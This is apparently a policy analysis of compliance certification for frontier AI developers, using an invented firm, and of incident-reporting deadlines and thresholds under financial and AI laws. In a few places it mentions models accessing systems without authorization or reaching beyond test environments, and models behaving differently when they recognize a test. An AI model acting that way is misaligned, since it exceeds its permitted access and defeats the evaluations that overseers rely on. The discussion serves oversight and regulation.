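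The certificate team should also read complaints from staff. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Illinois Act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to report on it to officers and directors each quarter. If an engineer complained in May that a team had skipped a test, a chief executive who certifies compliance the next spring will struggle to claim not to have been told.

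### Internal and outside reviewers

An internal team that doesn't report to the owners should then repeat some of the tests and challenge the owners' judgments about what counts as an exception. Such a team is one of the four layers that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for. The other three are controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reviewers' reports and ensures that management fixes problems. The controls are meant to cover risks including cyber, biological and chemical threats and models hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.

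The accord barely defines the external review. According to National Law Review, it sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and it doesn't require the results to be published. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews, or that accepts a scope too narrow to include the main risks. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but her example is good. Birch should list what its outside reviewer did not examine and give the list to the people who sign the certificate.

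Since September the signatories have mostly agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on December 3 to set deadlines for four goals. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls by December 31. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the September meeting without signing.

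The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that publicly make these voluntary commitments and then break them. It also asks whether a favorable audit would protect a company from government action, and who would decide whether controls are "robust". The accord doesn't resolve either question, so a developer can't count on a favorable audit as a defense.

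Illinois will have the first binding audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Morrison Foerster notes that the audit report must cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

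The federal FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925, would create two kinds of review. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The bill defines large developers mainly by spending of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those with spending above $10 billion and revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would judge whether their safeguards are good enough and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The summary does not mention a certificate signed by an officer.

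| Review | Question for the reviewer | Publication | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Did the developer substantially comply, or deviate materially? | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Enacted; starts in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Did the developer comply? | Redacted report | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Are the safeguards adequate? | None listed in the summary | Proposed |
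| White House accord | Do the controls work as intended? | None required | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It grew out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, and its sponsors introduced it on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-wrote the package, hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined bill could reach the floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The proposal could survive the change of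 majority, since Trahan, the bill's other main author, is a Democrat.

The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. It could override Illinois's audit requirement and would probably stop New York's AI office from creating a certificate.

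### Briefing the board and choosing who signs

Birch's board committee should receive the draft filing at least a month before the deadline, with every exception attached, including those management considers immaterial. The committee should also hear from the internal and outside reviewers without the chief executive in the room. Directors learn very little from a one-page summary that marks all 60 commitments green, because management chooses the colors and directors can't see which cases were disputed.

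Having the full board sign, which New York's transaction monitoring rule allows, might suit a company whose directors have been ignoring safety. But it spreads responsibility across people who mostly can't know whether a test took place before a launch. An independent committee is better informed, since under the accord it receives the reviewers' reports, and its members don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. But signing would give them a reason to defend the certificate when they should be questioning it, for example if an auditor found an error six months later.

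The chief executive and the head of safety are a better pair to sign, because the chief executive can delay a launch or pay for more testing and the head of safety knows what the tests found. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would have each developer name an officer responsible for its framework, and that person is a natural second signatory. If a separate executive protects the model weights, that executive should also sign, or at least give a sub-certificate, because the head of safety may know little about storage logs.

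A weakness of this arrangement is that the head of safety usually works for the chief executive. A head of safety who thinks the company should acknowledge noncompliance needs to be able to tell the committee directly, and the committee should have to approve their dismissal. Without these protections, the head of safety may add the second signature only to keep their job.

### What the signatories vouch for

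A certificate can state that the developer followed its process or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The public cares mostly about the risk, and a developer could run every promised test and still release a dangerous model. SB 1047's final statement of compliance covered a section that banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the officer signing it would have vouched for that risk as well as the process.

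There is no agreed measure of acceptable risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors define adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a judgment about society's interests, and a chief executive about to launch a model is badly placed to make it. The bill gives the judgment to licensed outsiders. ARI distinguishes "compliance assurance" (whether a developer follows its framework) from "adequacy assurance" (whether the framework is good enough), and would leave the second to the government.

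Birch's executives should therefore certify the process, as long as it includes the decision to deploy. New York already requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding to deploy. Birch can certify that before each deployment a named person reviewed the results and recorded a conclusion that the risk was within the framework's thresholds. A reviewer can check that claim, and Birch can't truthfully make it if the tests went badly and everyone ignored the results. Birch could also adopt SB 1047's separate assessment of how safeguards might fail even if staff follow the framework.

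New York's 2017 cybersecurity form required companies to certify full compliance, so one trivial lapse made an honest certificate impossible. SB 1047's statement had no materiality qualifier either, although many of the duties behind it required only reasonable care. Certifying material compliance fits better with the state bans, which cover only materially false or misleading statements. The risk is that signatories decide what is material after they have seen the exceptions, so Birch should define the term before the year starts. A workable definition would treat an exception as material if it removed a safeguard against catastrophic risk while a model was in use, or if it revealed a fault that could recur unnoticed.

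The last choice is what a signatory must have known to be liable. Under a perjury standard, like the one in SB 1047's drafts, the state generally has to prove that the officer knew the statement was false. Section 125 of California's Penal Code narrows that protection by treating an unqualified statement that someone doesn't know to be true as equivalent to one they know is false. Strict liability would punish the signatory for any material error, however careful they had been. It would make executives check more, but it might also drive away the well-informed head of safety whom a developer most needs to sign.

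The state bans on false statements already point to a middle course. New York's ban covers claims about a framework, as well as anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. California's law contains equivalent bans, and Illinois also penalizes false statements. New York exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption works much like a duty of reasonable inquiry, because an executive who signs without asking any questions might be sincere but would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable. The exemption would apply even to a certificate that Birch published voluntarily.

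A future rule could sensibly hold the company responsible for any materially false certificate, but hold the signatories personally responsible only if they knew it was false or failed to make reasonable inquiries.

### Birch's two exceptions

Suppose New York requires a certificate for 2027, due in April 2028. Birch made 100 deployment decisions during 2027, counting public releases, substantial updates and new extensive internal uses. Its reviewers test commitment 23 on a random sample of 25 of these decisions and find two exceptions.

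The first exception concerns a small update to a public model. Staff finished the tests on May 3, the head of safety approved the results in a meeting on May 4, and Birch released the update on May 5. The head of safety did not sign the written approval until May 7. The exception is immaterial because the minutes show that the review came before the release, so the safeguard worked and only the signature was late.

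The second exception is much worse. On September 6, research staff across the company began using a new model as a coding agent, with access to Birch's own software. The cyber and autonomy tests didn't finish until September 17, so for 11 days nobody at Birch knew whether the model would pass. The exception is material even though the model passed, because Birch ran it without the safeguard that was supposed to catch a dangerous model.

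Birch fully met 59 of its 60 commitments (98%), and 92% of the sampled decisions were in order. Both figures would be the same if the second exception had been another late signature, so percentages alone would not show the difference between the two exceptions.

The sample also can't rule out many other failures. If 21 of the 100 decisions had been defective, a random sample of 25 would still contain two or fewer of them about 5% of the time. Birch therefore needs to find the cause. The cause is that the launch system blocks public releases until the test results arrive but doesn't apply to internal launches. The sample included five of the 20 internal launches in 2027. The reviewers check the other 15 and find one more model that staff used before testing finished, this time for four days.

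If both original exceptions had been late signatures, and further checks had found nothing worse, Birch could have filed a certificate with this operative sentence:

> From January 1 to December 31, 2027, Birch materially complied with section 1421 of the New York General Business Law and with each version of its frontier AI framework then in force. We base this statement on the inquiries and records described in the annex.

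Late signatures could also become material. If ten of the 25 approvals were late, or if someone had backdated them months afterwards, the approvals would no longer show that anyone had made a decision before launch.

On the actual facts, Birch has to file an acknowledgment of noncompliance:

> In 2027 Birch did not materially comply with commitment 23 of its frontier AI framework, or with its duty under section 1421 to comply with that framework, because staff twice made extensive internal use of a new model before Birch completed the required tests, once for 11 days and once for four days.

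Birch would then state in the filing that its launch system has blocked untested internal launches since January 24, 2028, and that an outside reviewer will test the block by June 30. Birch's lawyers will dislike the operative sentence because in it the company admits breaching the Act as well as the framework. But if Birch concealed the two launches, the certificate would be a materially false statement about compliance, which would be a second breach.

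### Objections

Many critics will object that developers would be certifying compliance with rules they wrote themselves. ARI criticizes the current state laws for requiring frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. A certificate might encourage weaker frameworks, since "we may consider outside testing" is much safer to certify than "we will commission outside testing". New York specifies what a framework must cover and requires developers to justify changes to it. These rules let outsiders see when a developer weakens its framework, but they don't stop it from starting with a weak one. Minimum standards that developers don't write would be a better remedy. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and ARI wants standards that regulators update regularly. Until such standards exist, a certificate can show whether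 a developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate.

Nobody can verify a model's behavior the way they verify a login control. An administrator can list every account and see whether the second identity check is on, but testers cannot try every request a model might receive, and the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose Birch tries 300 times to make a model help with a cyberattack and never succeeds. If such attempts actually worked 1% of the time, Birch would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 tries, and a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

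This is a strong argument against certifying a model's behavior. The accord's signatories agreed to announce a process for controls that would "ensure" that models don't access systems in unexpected ways, and no careful executive should sign a certificate containing that word. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing third-party systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But the argument doesn't apply to most of Birch's 60 commitments. Records can show whether staff ran 300 trials before launch and whether the head of safety saw the results. The certificate should give the number of trials and the known limits of the tests, so that nobody mistakes a clean result for proof that the model is safe.

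Finally, personal liability may encourage defensive wording. An executive who fears a lawsuit will want to certify that the company "maintained processes reasonably designed to support alignment with its framework in all material respects", which could be true of almost any company. A regulator can prevent this fairly easily by writing the operative sentence itself and forbidding changes, and by asking signatories to describe their checks in their own words, as SB 1047 would have done. A fixed form can't stop executives from weakening the framework itself a year before they have to certify compliance, so Birch's committee should compare each new version with the last and ask why any "will" was changed to "may".

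## How financial regulators design incident deadlines and thresholds

An incident notice comes due while the firm is still working out what happened, so regulators have to decide how much a firm must know before its deadline starts to run. The five rules below set this starting point differently. Four are in force, but the fifth, the US critical-infrastructure law known as CIRCIA, has no final regulation yet.

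| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Content of first notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Part 500 | Firm determines that an incident occurred | Another regulator must be told, likely material harm, or ransomware | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | The department's online form |
| US bank regulators | Bank determines that a "notification incident" occurred | Actual or likely material disruption | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator | No set form |
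| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Company determines that the incident is material | Importance to a reasonable investor | Four business days | The public | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| EU's DORA | Firm classifies the incident as major | Mostly numerical criteria | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | National financial supervisor | Short description and the criteria met |
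| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Firm reasonably believes that an incident occurred | Substantial harm or disruption | 72 hours | Federal cybersecurity agency | Systems affected, dates, impact, methods used |

### New York's 72 hours

Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation, covers incidents at the licensed firm, its affiliates and outside vendors that hold its data. Under the 2023 text from the New York State Department of Financial Services, an event is reportable if it affects the firm and requires it to notify another government body or supervisor, is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of the firm's normal operations, or puts ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) into a material part of the firm's systems.

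The first test is easy to overlook. If a firm must report a breach to another state's attorney general, it must also report it to New York, even if the breach never threatened the firm's operations. National Securities, for example, failed to notify New York of incidents it had reported elsewhere.

After the first notice, the firm must answer the department's questions promptly and keep it informed of material changes and new information. The rule sets no end date for these updates.

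A firm that pays an extortionist must separately tell the department within 24 hours of the payment. Within 30 days it must also explain in writing why it had to pay, what alternatives it considered, and how it checked that the payment was lawful, including under US sanctions. Payment is an unusually good trigger because it happens at a recorded time and nobody has to judge how serious it is. This duty is also broader than the 72-hour one because it applies to a payment connected with any cybersecurity "event", a term that includes failed attacks. A firm could therefore have to report a payment without having had to report an incident.

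### The bank regulators' 36 hours

*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) is a joint rule from the three federal agencies that supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The rule has applied since May 2022 and covers accidents as well as attacks, so a failed server or a careless employee can cause a reportable incident.

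The incident must have actually harmed a computer system or its information. It must also have materially disrupted, or be reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue or value, or operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

A national bank can give notice with a short phone call to its supervisory office describing what it knows so far (OCC, 2021). A company that provides services to banks must alert the affected banks as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted those services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to. It doesn't have to judge how serious the disruption is for any particular bank, which it often could not know.

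### The SEC's four business days

Listed companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, requires a company to file one within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material. Under general securities law, an incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

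The company describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. It can leave out technical detail that would impede its response. If it does not yet know something the form requires, it says so and files an amendment later.

Because the filing is public, the rule allows a delay if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a national-security risk can justify a further delay of up to 60 days. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company disclosed the theft on July 12, twelve weeks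 after learning of it.

Banks want the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists letters from May to July 2025 on a petition to do so. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, then opened a review of the agency's wider disclosure rulebook, which he says produces a good deal of "undisputably immaterial information" (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). His statement does not name Item 1.05, but five trade associations raised it in their response. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that they asked the SEC to rescind the item or, failing that, to explicitly protect cyber disclosures from liability. The SEC does not appear to have proposed rescinding the item by December 2026, so listed companies should assume that they still have to file.

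### The EU's three reports

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the European Union since January 17, 2025. It splits the incident notice into three documents because a firm learns different things at different times.

A firm sends the *initial notification* within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The notification covers little more than what happened, when the firm detected it, which criteria it met and which countries it affected. The firm sends the *intermediate report* within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and updates it once normal service returns. This report adds the type of incident, the systems involved and any temporary fixes. The *final report*, due within a month of the latest intermediate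 report, gives the root cause and replaces estimated costs with actual ones.

The final report is much more useful because it comes later. A bank four hours into an outage can only guess at the root cause, and that guess might lead other banks to look for the wrong fault.

### CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It covers companies in 16 sectors, including finance, energy, health care and information technology, which will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The statute, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a covered company to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, and bars CISA from setting an earlier deadline. Covered companies must report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack behind it was too small to be reportable.

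The statute sets a minimum threshold for reportable incidents. An incident must involve at least a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on the safety of operational systems, a disruption of business, or unauthorized access through a compromised supplier. The report describes the affected systems, the estimated dates, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defenses in place, as far as the company knows them. The company must supplement its report until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. New York's rule has no such clear end point.

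The CIRCIA reporting rule is not yet in force. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) set out the proposed definitions, reports and exceptions. CISA then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). More than 1,200 people took part in its public meetings in June 2026. CISA also missed its September target, sending the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 11 (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

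CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organizations (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026)). These may include large AI developers, since information technology is one of the covered sectors, but coverage will depend on the final rule.

### Four kinds of threshold

New York's ransomware test is an example of an *event on a list*. Staff can apply it at any hour without a lawyer because they only have to check whether ransomware is on the systems, though they must still decide whether those systems are a "material part" of the whole. A list misses harmful incidents that its drafters didn't foresee. If an intruder silently altered account balances without using ransomware, New York would need another of its tests to catch the incident.

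New York and the bank regulators both use a test of *likely material harm*. This test covers unforeseen events, but it requires somebody to predict the consequences of an incident they don't yet understand. The bank regulators' 2021 proposal would have covered incidents that "could" cause serious disruption, and most commenters called it too broad. The agencies settled on "reasonably likely", which excludes remote possibilities. CIRCIA relies more on harm that has already occurred, which is easier to establish but delays the warning.

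*Materiality to investors* measures how much an incident matters to a company's shareholders. A $20 million theft would matter a great deal to the shareholders of a small lender and hardly at all to those of JPMorgan, though the customers of both might suffer equally. The test suits the SEC, whose job is to protect investors, but it would be a poor way to detect danger to the public, because a company can seriously harm outsiders without much effect on its share price.

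*Numerical criteria* are meant to lead two banks with the same outage to the same answer about whether to report it, and they let a supervisor check the arithmetic afterwards. The EU's criteria are the most developed example.

### Dogwood's outage

Dogwood is an invented Irish bank with 400,000 mobile-payment customers. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a faulty software update stops its app from making payments on one older model of phone. Staff notice at 9:10 and restore the service at 11:50. The fault affects 36,000 customers and 4,000 payments, compared with a daily average of 250,000 payments.

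Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, Dogwood first asks whether the incident affected a critical service. It did, because payment services require authorization from a regulator. The incident is then major if it meets at least two of these six thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold | Dogwood | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of counterparties; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterparty important to the firm's business objectives or to market efficiency | 9% of clients; 1.6% of payments by number and about the same by value | No |
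| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients or counterparties; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business | 300 complaints by 10:30 | Yes |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in services that support critical or important functions | 2 hours 50 minutes of downtime | Yes |
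| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more member states | Ireland only | No |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms business objectives or regulatory compliance; or malicious, unauthorized access that may lead to data loss | None | No |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to be | €70,000 | No |

Dogwood meets two thresholds, so the incident is major. If Dogwood classifies the outage as major at 11:30, the initial notification is due by 15:30. If it files that notification at 15:00, the intermediate report is due by 15:00 on Friday.

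If the engineers had fixed the app at 10:55, Dogwood would have met only the reputation threshold and owed no report. A fix at 11:05 would have required one, although customers would barely have noticed the difference. Any numerical threshold creates cutoffs like this, which give a bank an incentive to argue about when the downtime began. The regulation limits one way around them by counting minor incidents as one major incident if they recur within six months from the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria.

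The criteria aren't purely numerical either. Dogwood had to judge whether 300 complaints amounted to "repetitive complaints", and that judgment decided the outcome. Once a critical service is affected, malicious access that may lead to data loss is also enough by itself, so it is in effect on a list of reportable events.

An American bank would probably not have to report the same outage. New York's rule, Item 1.05 and CIRCIA all concern unauthorized acts, and Dogwood caused its outage by accident. The bank regulators do cover accidents, but three hours without payments for 9% of customers is probably not a material disruption to a material portion of them.

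### Delay by not deciding

Suppose an intruder gets into the payment systems of Elm, a fictional publicly traded bank licensed in New York. By 9 a.m. on Monday, Elm's analysts have strong evidence that the intruder has disrupted payments across the country. Its incident committee does not meet until 9 a.m. on Friday, when it determines that the incident is reportable and material.

If CIRCIA were in force, its 72 hours would run from the evidence and end on Thursday morning, before the committee had met. The bank regulators' 36 hours would run from the committee's decision and end at 9 p.m. on Saturday. New York's 72 hours would end the following Monday, and the SEC's four business days the following Thursday. The bank regulators' 36-hour notice would therefore be due two and a half days after CIRCIA's 72-hour notice. A regulator that wants earlier notice should consider the trigger before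 shortening the deadline.

The bank regulators chose a trigger that firms wanted. Their proposal would have started the notice period when a bank "believed in good faith" that a notification incident had occurred. Commenters said this was unclear and asked for a "determination", or a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident had occurred. The final rule uses "determines". A determination leaves a dated record, which makes lateness easy to measure, but the bank controls the date. The rule also requires notice "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline for making the determination. Regular contact with examiners probably limits how far banks can abuse this by delaying, since a bank can't easily hide a week-long outage from them.

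New York's rule has a similar weakness. The phrase "as promptly as possible" discourages a firm from using all 72 hours, but the rule sets no deadline for the firm to determine that an incident has occurred.

The SEC dealt with the problem more directly by requiring, in an instruction to Item 1.05, that a company determine materiality "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, including a board committee that deliberately puts off its meeting and a company that rewrites its procedures to give itself more time. Elm's committee would have to explain why it waited until Friday. It might have a good reason if it was waiting for a forensic report it needed to estimate the damage.

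CIRCIA avoids the problem by basing the deadline on when Elm reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, rather than requiring a determination. This standard produces some false alarms, but an investigator can apply it by checking the logs and messages that Elm's staff had seen. DORA combines the two approaches by requiring notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. However, a firm that first classifies an incident as major after the 24 hours have passed gets four hours from that point. A regulator could close this gap by treating an incident as reportable whenever the firm has not reached a decision within a day of learning about it.

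Firms do delay in this way. In 2021 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, found malicious code on a device that gave staff remote access to its network. A separate SEC rule for market operators required immediate notice unless the company immediately concluded that the effect was trivial. Staff took four days to reach that conclusion and did not tell the SEC in the meantime. The company paid a $10 million penalty in 2024, even though the intrusion turned out to be minor.

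### What the filings show

The expected number of notices depends heavily on the threshold. When writing their rule, the bank regulators estimated about 150 notification incidents a year across all the banks they supervise. CISA predicted more than 200,000 reports by 2033 in its analysis of its 2024 proposal. An agency can read and follow up on 150 notices individually, but with tens of thousands a year it needs standard forms and software to find the few that matter. CISA has started on this. MeriTalk reports that the agency's updated voluntary form, released in November, uses standard terms for attackers' methods so that staff can spot connections between incidents.

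There seems to be no published figure for the share of notices filed late under any of the five rules. Nobody can calculate the true rate, because the total would have to include incidents that firms never reported. New York's enforcement cases show that some notices are very late (Healthplex took more than four months), but they are little help in estimating how often this happens.

The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed about 75 disclosures that 48 companies made in roughly the first year of the SEC's rule. It found that 78% came within eight days of the incident's discovery, but fewer than 10% described a material impact. Some companies reported incidents that they had not found to be material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to disclose that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' email, and stated that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations.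 That May, the SEC's staff asked companies to put such voluntary disclosures under a different item so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

Early notices can also be badly wrong. In its first filing on the February 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, UnitedHealth attributed the attack to a suspected nation-state hacker and said it had not determined that a material financial impact was reasonably likely. The attackers were a criminal ransomware group. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion that year and exposed the data of roughly 190 million people. The first filing would have misled an investor who relied on it, but its warning that Change Healthcare was under attack was still useful to other hospital suppliers, despite the inaccuracies.

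*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. Companies seem to withhold the worst attacks when they can, which is a good reason to make disclosure mandatory. However, part of the larger fall may be investors punishing the concealment.

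The other study looked at security. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used differences in when American states adopted breach-notification laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. Those laws require companies to warn the people whose data they lost, who can then freeze their credit. The result doesn't carry over easily to a confidential notice to a regulator, which helps only if the regulator acts on it.

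### The case for early notice and the case against

Regulators plan to use incident notices mostly to warn others and offer help. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC want to learn of emerging threats before they spread, arrange technical assistance for the victim and compare incidents across banks. If three banks report failed payments on the same morning and all use the same software vendor, their regulators can see the link before any of the banks can. The FDIC staff memo *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) adds that the agency may learn sooner of the rare incident that threatens a bank's survival. A later part of the federal statute on govinfo also requires federal agencies to pass the cyber reports they receive to CISA within 24 hours, so a notice to one agency can inform a warning from another.

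Most of the 35 comments on the proposal to make banks report incidents within 36 hours supported it, and only four opposed it. The opponents argued that the duty would be burdensome or duplicative and could impede the response to an incident. Reporting does distract responders on the first day, when the lawyers want to interview the same engineer who understands the problem. But the amount of distraction depends mainly on how much the first notice must contain. A phone call to a supervisor takes ten minutes, while a full CIRCIA report, which must describe the defenses in place and the weaknesses exploited, could take a small team most of a day.

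The complaint about duplicate filings is stronger. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. Existing duties, including a 72-hour rule for defense contractors, stay in place alongside CIRCIA (Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*). Congress anticipated this objection and directed Homeland Security to harmonize reporting requirements as far as practicable (govinfo). The law also excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it must give substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

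That exception applies only when the other agency is federal and has an agreement with CISA to share reports, so a bank that has already notified New York would still have to notify CISA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting firms file under DORA and several other EU laws through a single entry point. This would end the repeated filing but keep all of the duties.

Companies also warn that, under its proposed threshold, CISA would be flooded with low-impact reports and would collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The first warning is plausible given CISA's own prediction, and a higher threshold would be the obvious remedy. On the second, the statute shields reports from public-records requests and restricts regulators from using them against the company that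 filed. A company that fails to report loses these protections. Under the statute's noncompliance section, available on govinfo, CISA can ask the company for the information and then issue a subpoena.

The fear that notices help attackers applies mainly to the SEC's rule, because its filings are public. An intruder who reads that a company has found one compromised system learns that the company may have missed the others. Criminals have also tried to use the rule to pressure victims. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV claimed to have broken into MeridianLink, a software company that serves lenders, and then complained to the SEC that the company had not filed under Item 1.05. The complaint had no basis because the rule had not yet taken effect, but the threat would be more credible today.

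Companies can omit technical details, and the Attorney General can delay a filing only if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A company whose only concern is that publicity would help an extortionist must still file on time. This concern is a reasonable argument for changing Item 1.05, perhaps to allow a short delay while an intruder is still inside the network. The argument is weak against the other four rules because they send the notice to an authority that can keep it confidential.

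## What AI laws require developers to report, to whom and by when

Under the AI laws, as under most of the financial rules, developers report incidents to government agencies in confidence. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable event in almost identical words but set different deadlines. The European Union uses a much wider definition and varies the deadline with the type of harm. As of December 2026, only the California and EU duties are in force, and those in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027.

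### California's 15 days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Like New York, California requires a warning within 24 hours when danger is imminent, and a careful developer would send the 15-day report as well.

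California's SB 53 does not define "discovering". Suppose an engineer reads a log on March 1, and the legal team concludes on March 20 that the log shows a critical safety incident. On a cautious reading, the 15-day reporting period begins on March 1. A developer could argue that it begins on March 20, and the law has no wording about reasonable belief to settle the matter.

The report covers the same four points as New York's form. Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

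These reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only large frontier developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

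SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The reporting duty uses the narrower definition, which counts unauthorized access to model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition in the whistleblower chapter also counts unauthorized access that causes property loss, but it only helps to identify which employees that chapter protects.

### New York's four kinds of incident

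The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred. The 2026 rewrite of New York's RAISE Act recognizes the same four kinds of incident as California and Illinois law.

The definition starts with "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means moving the weights out of the developer's systems. A single minor injury is enough, but it must result from the access. If a thief copies a model in January and uses it to sabotage a hospital in June, the theft can't become reportable before June.

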